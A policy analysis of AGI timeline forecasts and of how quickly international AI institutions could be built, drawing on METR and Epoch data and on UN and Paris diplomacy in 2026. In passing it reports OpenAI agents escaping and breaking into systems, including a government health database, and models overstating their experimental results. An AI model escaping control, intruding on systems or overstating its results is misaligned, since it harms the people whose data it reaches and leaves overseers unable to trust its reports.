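METR's figures for individual models are imprecise. In January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in little more than four months, so errors of this kind hardly affect the forecast dates.

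The choice of tasks matters far more. METR needs tasks with a clear description and a checkable result, and much ordinary work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own offices. Naam calculated that, on the benchmark trend, the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

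Naam got the benchmark figure by converting scores on a different index into task lengths, which critics consider unreliable, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude. The gap is a factor of 133, or about seven doublings, so if both measures grew equally fast, real work would trail the benchmark by about two years and the benchmark would still give useful early warning. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the trend. If that continues, the delay will grow and the benchmark will become less useful for predicting when AI can do whole jobs.

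#### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, uses such trends to forecast dates. Its model originally estimated the AI time horizon at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

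Some forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and that the gain doubles every six months. If AI that could replace programmers would make the work 9 times as fast, the gain has to reach 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. Raising the threshold to 17 times would add only six months. Keeping it at 9 but assuming the gain doubles every year would add two years, so the forecast depends more on the measured trend than on the threshold.

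On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

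Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive the change mostly from two of METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped progress up by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's factor anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6, and the 80% was a guess. The authors say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion.

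### Statements by company leaders

In early 2025, Demis Hassabis forecast that AGI was five or ten years away. By October 2026, he expected it in two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things that people typically can. On November 25, Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

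These men see models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them. They also run or work for companies that need investors, and they seldom explain how what they have seen leads to the dates they give. Legg at least gives a probability and a deadline, so his forecast can be assessed in January 2028, even if people disagree about whether he was right.

Stating a forecast precisely makes it easier to check. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a claim that events could confirm or refute, and put its probability at about 6%. That estimate predates METR's study. The deadline is now only months away, so this is one of the few leaders' forecasts that policymakers will soon be able to check.

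### What the evidence of late 2026 shows

| Evidence | Result | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic, November 5 | Models improve at about 1.9 times the earlier rate | Well-specified tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November | A record of 174, up from 169 | Many benchmarks combined |
| Epoch AI's tests on its own work, November 17 | None of six models met the standard for staff on any task | Real research tasks |
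| Epoch AI's invention test, October 7 | Models achieved 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | Finding a new training method |
| METR's capability update, November 20 | Longer tasks, but no useful AI-designed evaluation | Software tasks and judgement |

METR's main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which merges many test scores into one scale. The index's annual gain rose from about 15 points to 29 after October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind"). Bot Mutiny gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean part of the acceleration isn't real, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

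"Twice as fast" is also accurate only if every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units in the way a thermometer does. If points above 160 are easier to gain than those below, scores could accelerate while ability grew steadily. It is equally possible that they are harder to gain, in which case the scores could understate any acceleration. This is a good reason not to read much into the exact factor, but a weaker reason to doubt that something sped up, because METR also looked at staffing, computing power and internal evidence that Anthropic later withheld. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

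The public version of the index supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain that would have taken roughly four months at that rate took two months.

Epoch AI then tested the leading models on tasks from its own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The two scored nearly the same on the index, but when Epoch AI's staff graded their work by hand, Fable reached about 82% of the required standard and Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of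 dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

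These findings are compatible. Narayanan argues that AI learns best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. People who expect AGI soon think that AI will develop this judgement after a short delay, or that it can speed up research a great deal without it. Those who expect AGI later think this judgement requires methods nobody has found yet. One model's score of 82% doesn't show whether the last 18 points will take a year or a decade. Repeating tests like Epoch's for a year would do more to settle the disagreement than another record on the index.

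### How reliable the forecasts are

No forecasting method has a track record on AGI itself. The dates of a few forecasts have passed, but those forecasts were too vague to score. Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026 did not specify a test for whether it had come true, so both sides could claim to have been right.

Forecasts of smaller steps toward AGI can be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. That is a respectable result for a scenario many people considered absurd, although the authors graded their own predictions.

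Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks is weak evidence of who is right about AGI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups may agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Years of good short-term forecasts might therefore not settle their dispute.

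The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. In the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and in November the whole group returned to 2027 for the more demanding milestone of replacing researchers. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a policy that takes ten years to carry out can't follow a date that moves by a year or more every few months.

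#### Shared evidence

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on large global risks, reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because it appears across independent methods.

The methods are less independent than they look. The extrapolations are based on METR's measure, the AI Futures model used it as an anchor, and the expert panel was asked questions that refer to it. The people overlap as well. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, a single METR study led many commentators to revise their timelines within two weeks. One was the podcaster Dwarkesh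 Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures forecast appeared on November 10, and Chinese readers could read about it two days later.

If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of one half, the average of ten forecasters is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Nobody has measured r for AGI forecasters, but an official who has collected ten short timelines should ask how many of them would still hold if METR's figures were wrong.

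People who share good evidence ought to converge, so it is not a fault in itself that forecasters talk to one another. Their incentives are a separate worry. Executives raise money on the promise of AGI, safety organisations attract donors and attention when the danger seems close, and well-known sceptics would lose face by changing sides. Surveys of rank-and-file researchers are less affected by these incentives, but they are slow, and respondents may know little about unreleased models.

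#### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an earthquake, can change when the event happens. If investors expect AGI by 2030, they may pay for the data centres that make it possible, and a government with the same expectation may decide that it must win a race. A forecast can also delay AGI if it frightens governments into slowing companies down. The AI Futures forecast is rightly conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If a law like Amodei's passed and the superhuman researcher arrived in 2030, observers would not know whether the forecast had been wrong or had led to a delay.

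Measures of AI progress can have the same influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Such prominence gives companies a reason to train models for the kind of task the chart measures, and its line may then rise faster than the models' general ability.

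Political statements can be mistaken for additional evidence. The European Commission cited company heads when it had to defend von der Leyen's date. Negele and colleagues quoted her remark at the start of their study to show that politicians now take short timelines seriously. They didn't use it as evidence for a date, but a hurried reader could count the executives, the Commission and the study as three separate sources.

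### Four claims, graded

The grades below are based on the evidence available in early December 2026. "Strong" means several kinds of evidence support the claim. "Fair" means good evidence supports it, but there is also serious evidence against it. "Weak" means the claim depends on one contested step or conflicts with most of the evidence.

| Claim | Meaning of AGI | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AGI *could* arrive "within this decade" | Matches people at most cognitive tasks | Strong |
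| AGI *will probably* arrive "within this decade" | Matches people at most cognitive tasks | Fair |
| The same | Beats 90% of professionals in every desk occupation | Weak |
| AGI could arrive in "one to five years" | Can replace AI researchers | Fair |
| AGI will arrive between "2030 and 2040" | Does most economically useful cognitive work | Fair as a central estimate, weak as a limit |
| AGI is "decades away" | Can do every job, including physical ones | Fair |
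| The same | Matches people at most cognitive tasks | Weak |

Forecasts support the claim that AGI could arrive within this decade, as the report of Glenn's panel says. Task trends, updated computing models, company leaders and a substantial minority of surveyed researchers all allow for it. The open letter of March 2026 said "most likely", which requires much stronger evidence. Legg and Hassabis would agree with the letter, but Epoch's tests show that the best models still fall short of ordinary professional standards. Under the expert panel's strict definition of AGI, the typical member's answers imply only a 20% chance by 2039, and so considerably less by 2030. The expert panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks and answered before METR's study, so its figure should probably be higher, but hardly above 50%.

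The Council of former Assembly presidents wrote "1-5 years" in 2024. Counted from now, that range runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2031. The later part is almost the same claim as "within this decade". The early part depends heavily on METR's study and on forecasts derived from it. This early part has fair support if AGI means AI that can take over AI research, but little if it means AI that can do nearly every office job. Documents that use the phrase should give calendar years, because otherwise the deadline will move later with every reprint.

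Negele and colleagues based their range of 2030 to 2040 "or even earlier" on surveys, platforms and models, and on a check of whether computing power, data or algorithms would run short. They included nothing published after November 2025. Metaculus's forecast of 2033 still falls within the range. Evidence from 2026 has made "or even earlier" more important, but policy texts that quote only the two years omit it. The expert panel, however, put most of the probability on AGI arriving after 2040 or never.

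"Decades away" can mean any date from 2046 onwards. For machines that can do every job, the median forecasts of 2047 and 2116 support it, and robots still lag well behind software. For cognitive work, it remains possible, and informed people defend it, usually by arguing that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It is much weaker as a planning assumption, because anyone who relies on it has to be confident that AI will still lack judgement in twenty years, and the tests that show models failing at judgement are only a few months old.

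## Whether international institutions can be built in time

If AGI arrives around 2030, a treaty that takes ten years will be too late, but a warning system that takes one year could be ready. The time needed to build an institution therefore matters as much as the forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it is easier to estimate because governments have built international institutions for dangerous technologies before.

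### How long earlier agreements took

People who propose institutions for AI mostly cite agreements on nuclear energy, the ozone layer and the climate. The table shows how long each agreement took to enter into force, measured from the first official proposal that led to it.

| Agreement | First official proposal | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953: President Eisenhower's speech to the UN | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
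| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | October 1958: Ireland's draft resolution | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | May 1981: the UN Environment Programme starts work on a convention | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 years 8 months |
| UN climate convention | December 1988: the General Assembly asks what a convention might contain | May 1992 | March 1994 | 5 years 3 months |

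The average is seven years. Ratification alone, after the text was finished, took between nine months and nearly two years.

An agreement can be in force long before it achieves its main purpose. The IAEA approved its first safeguards system only in 1961, and for decades its inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. They got wider powers only after they discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions until the Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005, 16 years after the Assembly's request.

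The average also leaves out failures. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. The closest precedent for AI may be the talks on autonomous weapons, which governments have held in Geneva since 2014. Xinhua reports that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a binding agreement.

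Accidents can shorten lead times. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents with effects across borders, and it came into force a month later. It helped that the subject was narrow, the Soviet Union had been badly embarrassed, and the IAEA already existed to host the talks and run the reporting system.

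### The UN's record on AI

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Guterres proposes an advisory body on AI |
| October 2023 | The advisory body is formed |
| September 2024 | It publishes its final report, and states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises more cooperation on AI |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
| July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report, and the first Dialogue meets in Geneva |
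| May 2027 | Next Dialogue |
| 2027 | The panel's first full report |
| 2027 or 2028 | Review of both bodies |

The first Dialogue took place two years and nine months after the advisory body was formed, faster than any agreement in the earlier table. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue has power over anyone. Dickinson's *AI explained*, written for UN News, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the Dialogue is a place to talk. Even so, states took eleven months after the Compact to settle how the two would work.

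The resolution's modest design probably helped it pass. According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted it by consensus on a day when the United States cast the only vote against another text. The advisory body had recommended seven measures in the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), including an AI office in the UN Secretariat, a standards exchange and a global fund. The 2025 resolution created two of the seven. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a fund at the Dialogue the following July.

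The coming review is the only scheduled chance to strengthen the two bodies. Tony Oweke, who helped secure their creation as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*) that the review might give them "more teeth". He added that any member state can introduce a resolution at any time, so timing is less of an obstacle than politics.

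Once the panel existed, it could work quickly. By the time the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel had published an account of the July escape of OpenAI's agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A new expert body could not have done that in two months. This is a good argument for creating even weak institutions early, because setting them up takes most of the lead time.

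### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The largest difference is that nuclear institutions came after the technology, whereas people now want AGI institutions to come first. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The IAEA opened 12 years later, and the NPT came into force almost 25 years after the test, by which time five countries had tested bombs. These institutions were still useful despite being late, because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it and few governments could build one. People who expect AGI to escape human control think institutions built afterward would be too late. The nuclear record is more reassuring for those who expect gradual change.

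The NPT also had a definition that was easy to apply. It counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. An explosion is hard to hide or dispute, whereas people who have seen the same test results still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

Another objection, from Kapoor and Narayanan, is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track chips instead, but chips also have many ordinary uses.

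Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, so a treaty between governments bound the people who built the bombs. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. A state that signs an AI treaty therefore has to make its companies comply, which requires a domestic law and regulators who understand the technology. The panel says most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid technological change.

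The bargain behind the NPT would also be harder to repeat with AI. The treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb. Suppliers could share reactor fuel while guarding bomb material because the two are different. But an AI model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. A government could let other countries use a model under supervision without giving them a copy, though they would then depend on that government's goodwill.

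#### Ozone and climate

The ozone agreements are a closer analogy for AI in some ways. A small number of chemical companies made most of the harmful gases, and a few companies in two countries now build almost all the leading AI models. Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day, and at first it required them only to halve their use of the main gases. They later agreed to a complete ban, restricted trade with non-members and paid for poorer countries to adapt. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

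The chemical companies, however, could sell substitutes for the banned gases. Buyers who want a more capable AI model have no substitute for one. In this respect AI is closer to climate change, where governments have to give up something valuable and have mostly been slow to do so. Testing or reporting rules would cost AI companies much less than a limit on capability, so the ozone precedent is more encouraging for those rules.

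### What an early start is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that an institution takes eight years to build. If governments start in 2026, it will be ready in 2034, and if they wait four years, it will be ready in 2038. The chance that it is ready in time is the chance that AGI has not arrived by then.

| Timeline | AGI by 2034 | AGI by 2038 | Ready in time if started in 2026 | Ready in time if started in 2030 | Gain from starting now |
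|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 95% | 98% | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Middling | 45% | 60% | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Long | 8% | 12% | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

Starting to build an institution early helps only if AGI arrives after the institution would be completed with an early start but before it would be completed with a delayed one. In the notation used earlier, with s for the starting year, L for the lead time and d for the delay, the gain is F(s + L + d) − F(s + L). On very short timelines AGI will probably arrive before either completion date, and on long ones it will probably arrive after both. People with intermediate timelines therefore have the most reason to start now on institutions that take a long time to build, although people with the shortest timelines often argue for them most urgently.

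The result is different for a measure that takes one year, such as a channel for reporting incidents. Suppose the chance of AGI rises from 20% by 2027 to 80% by 2031 on the very short timeline, from 3% to 28% on the middling one, and from 1% to 5% on the long one. Starting now instead of in 2030 then raises the chance of having the measure ready before AGI by 60, 25 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

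An institution that takes a long time to build may still be a better choice than a quick measure if it would prevent much more harm. Suppose the institution would prevent 10% of the harm from AGI if it were ready in time, while the quick measure would prevent only 2%. The benefit of starting either one now is the increase in its chance of being ready in time, multiplied by the share of harm it would prevent.

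| Timeline | Strong institution, eight years | Quick measure, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.3% of the harm | 1.2% |
| Middling | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Long | 0.4% | 0.08% |

The quick measure is four times as valuable as the strong institution on the very short timeline, but the institution is three times as valuable as the quick measure on the middle one. An official who gave each timeline equal weight would get about 0.7% for the institution and 0.6% for the quick measure. On these figures, the official should start both, since an incident channel needs a small fraction of the money and diplomats that a treaty does.

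#### When waiting makes sense

Governments might also design a better institution in 2030, when they know more about AI. On the middling timeline, waiting reduces the chance of being ready from 55% to 40%, so the later institution would have to be about 1.4 times as effective (55/40) to make up for the delay. On the very short timeline, it would have to be 2.5 times as effective. On the long timeline, a 5% improvement would be enough, so someone who is confident that AGI is decades away can reasonably wait.

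Governments can also do part of the work without committing themselves. If drafting texts and testing inspection methods takes two of the eight years, governments could do both now and still leave the political decision until 2030. The institution would then be ready in 2036 instead of 2038. If the probability of AGI rises evenly between 2034 and 2038 on the middling timeline, those two years secure half of the 15-point gain.

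These calculations treat an institution that arrives after AGI as worthless, but the nuclear institutions were late and still did some good. The more useful a late institution would be, the less it matters whether governments finish it before AGI arrives. The calculations also treat lead time as fixed, although an alarming accident might cut it from eight years to one.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

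In its preliminary report of July 2026, the United Nations scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. The panel says that governing under uncertainty is normal, but that AI differs from other cases in that capabilities are advancing faster than regulation, a few companies and states build the leading systems, AI agents are a break from earlier software, and some mistakes may be irreversible.

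The panel's account of future capabilities contains no years, at least where it sets out possible trajectories.

| Period | What the panel expects |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, wide use of models that reason, early agents that handle real tasks |
| Medium term | AI that understands cause and effect, networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, established governance frameworks |
| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor |

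Leaving out dates avoids false precision, and 40 scientists from every region would have struggled to agree on any. But the list places governance frameworks in the medium term and self-improving agents in the long term, which implies that the rules will come first. METR's findings at Anthropic four months later make that order less safe to assume.

The panel does look at rates of progress elsewhere. It cites the rapid growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and expects agents to handle tasks of days or weeks "soon". GPT-6 Astra did so that September. It also notes that AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress.

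The panel writes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the question is how to apply them. Audits, licences and liability laws do already exist. But the claim fits less well with the panel's description of the bodies that would independently assess AI as "embryonic", or with its finding that the existing instruments, of more than 40 types, rarely include any measurement of whether they work. A government can copy the law on aircraft inspection in a few months, but it can't inspect anything until it has inspectors and a reliable test.

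The ozone agreements show that governments can act before they have proof. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. The convention contained few obligations, but it gave governments a forum and a procedure to use once the hole was discovered. The UN's panel and Dialogue could do the same for AI if states were willing to follow them with binding rules.

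At the report's launch, Guterres advised governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so it could not say which step should come first. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggest several steps the UN could take at once. It could give the panel a formal channel into the Dialogue before May, collect existing safety standards into a common baseline, and set up a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend. These steps are all quick, and none depends on when AGI arrives. They would make the Dialogue better informed but would not give it any authority over developers.

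### The autumn of 2026

#### High-level week

In the last week of September, heads of state and government gave their annual speeches to the General Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) puts the number of leaders who mentioned it at 135, up from three in 2017. Before the speeches, Guterres repeated a concern from people who work on the technology that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

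On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain and is therefore a matter of international security. Delegates could also discuss recent incidents, including the July break-ins and a case Australia's prime minister disclosed that day, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

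This argument rested mostly on present incidents and the fear that more capable systems would cause worse ones, so a later date for AGI would hardly have weakened it. The main objection was to the UN's role, and it did not depend on timelines either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position someone can hold even while expecting AGI next year.

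The week's most concrete result was a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions. The deal came from outside the UN's universal bodies and involves only two governments, but the UN panel estimates that their countries have 90% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI clusters.

#### A framework within a year

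Guterres called for a framework on November 23 in Barbados, at the close of a summit on AI safety. It could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres described AI as "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said that governments were too often "playing catch-up".

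*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes Guterres's argument about speed, that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself". The next day, at the Security Council, he relied more on present harm, citing AI that helps select targets in war and AI-generated falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate. Only the Barbados speech gave governments a deadline, and the reports of the two speeches mention no forecast of AGI.

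The deadline is realistic only for a modest framework. A shared list of minimum safety tests, or a duty to report serious incidents, could be ready in a year if the United States and China wanted it. But states needed eleven months just to agree on the terms of a panel and a forum without powers. If they finished a treaty by November 2027, and ratification took as long as it did for the four earlier agreements, the treaty would come into force between August 2028 and September 2029. Independent oversight would then need staff and access to the companies.

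Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the call for eleven of its twelve months. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of successor critical for the UN's work on AI.

Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reports. For many of the countries that attended, this matters more than the summit's other subject. Combining the two may slow negotiations, but it gives poorer countries a reason to support a framework that would otherwise mainly regulate companies elsewhere.

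#### The Paris Call

On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and produced a declaration on AI safety. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), these governments and companies signed it:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
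- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The list changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are not among the governments, but the companies include Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to others.

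Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides commit in general terms to share information and give early warning. The declaration sets no limit on what a model may do and creates no body to check the promises. On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

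*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth. This is accurate, but the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter because those companies build two of the strongest models and their own government did not sign. Companies can join such a declaration even if their governments refuse to, but they can leave it just as easily.

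The declaration gives no date for AGI. It relies more on general uncertainty than either UN event did, citing "growing autonomy", "emergent capabilities" and early signs of serious harm. It also mentions misuse in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, which is partly a present danger.

| Event | What mainly carried the argument | Date for AGI in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting, September | Recent incidents, and fear of worse ones | None reported |
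| Guterres's call, November | The speed of AI compared with that of institutions, then present harm | None reported |
| Paris Call, November | Uncertainty about more autonomous systems, and misuse | None |

In 2025, Glenn's panel based its case to the UN on the claim that AGI would arrive within the decade. By the autumn of 2026, the most prominent diplomatic efforts no longer relied on that claim, because the incidents had given governments a reason to act. A case based on incidents is harder to refute, but it doesn't establish how fast governments must move. If they respond only to harms they have seen, they will tend to build institutions suited to the last incident.

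### Fast designs and strong ones

| Design | Precedent | Time taken | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between two governments | United States and Soviet Union, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 | 10 months | Carry warnings |
| Voluntary declaration | Paris Call | One meeting, after preparation | State promises that signatories may ignore |
| Accident-reporting treaty run by an existing agency | Convention after Chernobyl | 6 months | Oblige members to report |
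| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | 7 months | Bind every UN member |
| Scientific panel | The UN's panel on AI | Nearly 3 years to a first report | Supply evidence |
| Convention with later protocols | Ozone and climate | 5 to 8 years, longer for binding climate targets | Set limits for members |
| Agency with inspectors, backed by a treaty | IAEA and NPT | 4 years to open the agency, 16 until the treaty was in force | Check compliance |

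Stronger institutions usually take longer to build, but the Security Council is an exception. It can bind every country within months, or even days, if none of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution. The United States and China are both permanent members, so a resolution on AI would need the consent of the two governments it would affect most, which may never come. Putting a resolution into practice can also be slow. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, left states to pass and enforce their own laws, and some took many years to do so.

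This suggests that the lead time for most designs depends more on political will than on paperwork. If so, the eight years in the calculation are a poor guide to how long a treaty would take after an AI accident that frightened both the American and Chinese governments. They might agree on one in a few months. They would still need a way to verify it, and nobody can train hundreds of inspectors or invent a dependable test for deceptive models in that time. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for verification work than for treaty negotiations, because a crisis would speed up the negotiations far more.

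Moving quickly also means including fewer countries. Two governments can set up a hotline quickly because they don't have to consult anyone else, whereas 163 countries sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that a few AI companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. Most countries can't apply those brakes, but they can insist on being told when something goes wrong. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests in the same article that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

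The United States and China could also extend their small agreement on incidents to other countries, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did with theirs, and let the UN panel analyse the reports. Governments would get a working alert system within a year or two, and officials would gain experience that a later inspection agency could use. This system would not stop a company from training a dangerous model, but if AGI arrives before 2030, few stronger international arrangements are likely to be ready, so the rest of the protection will have to come from national laws and the companies.
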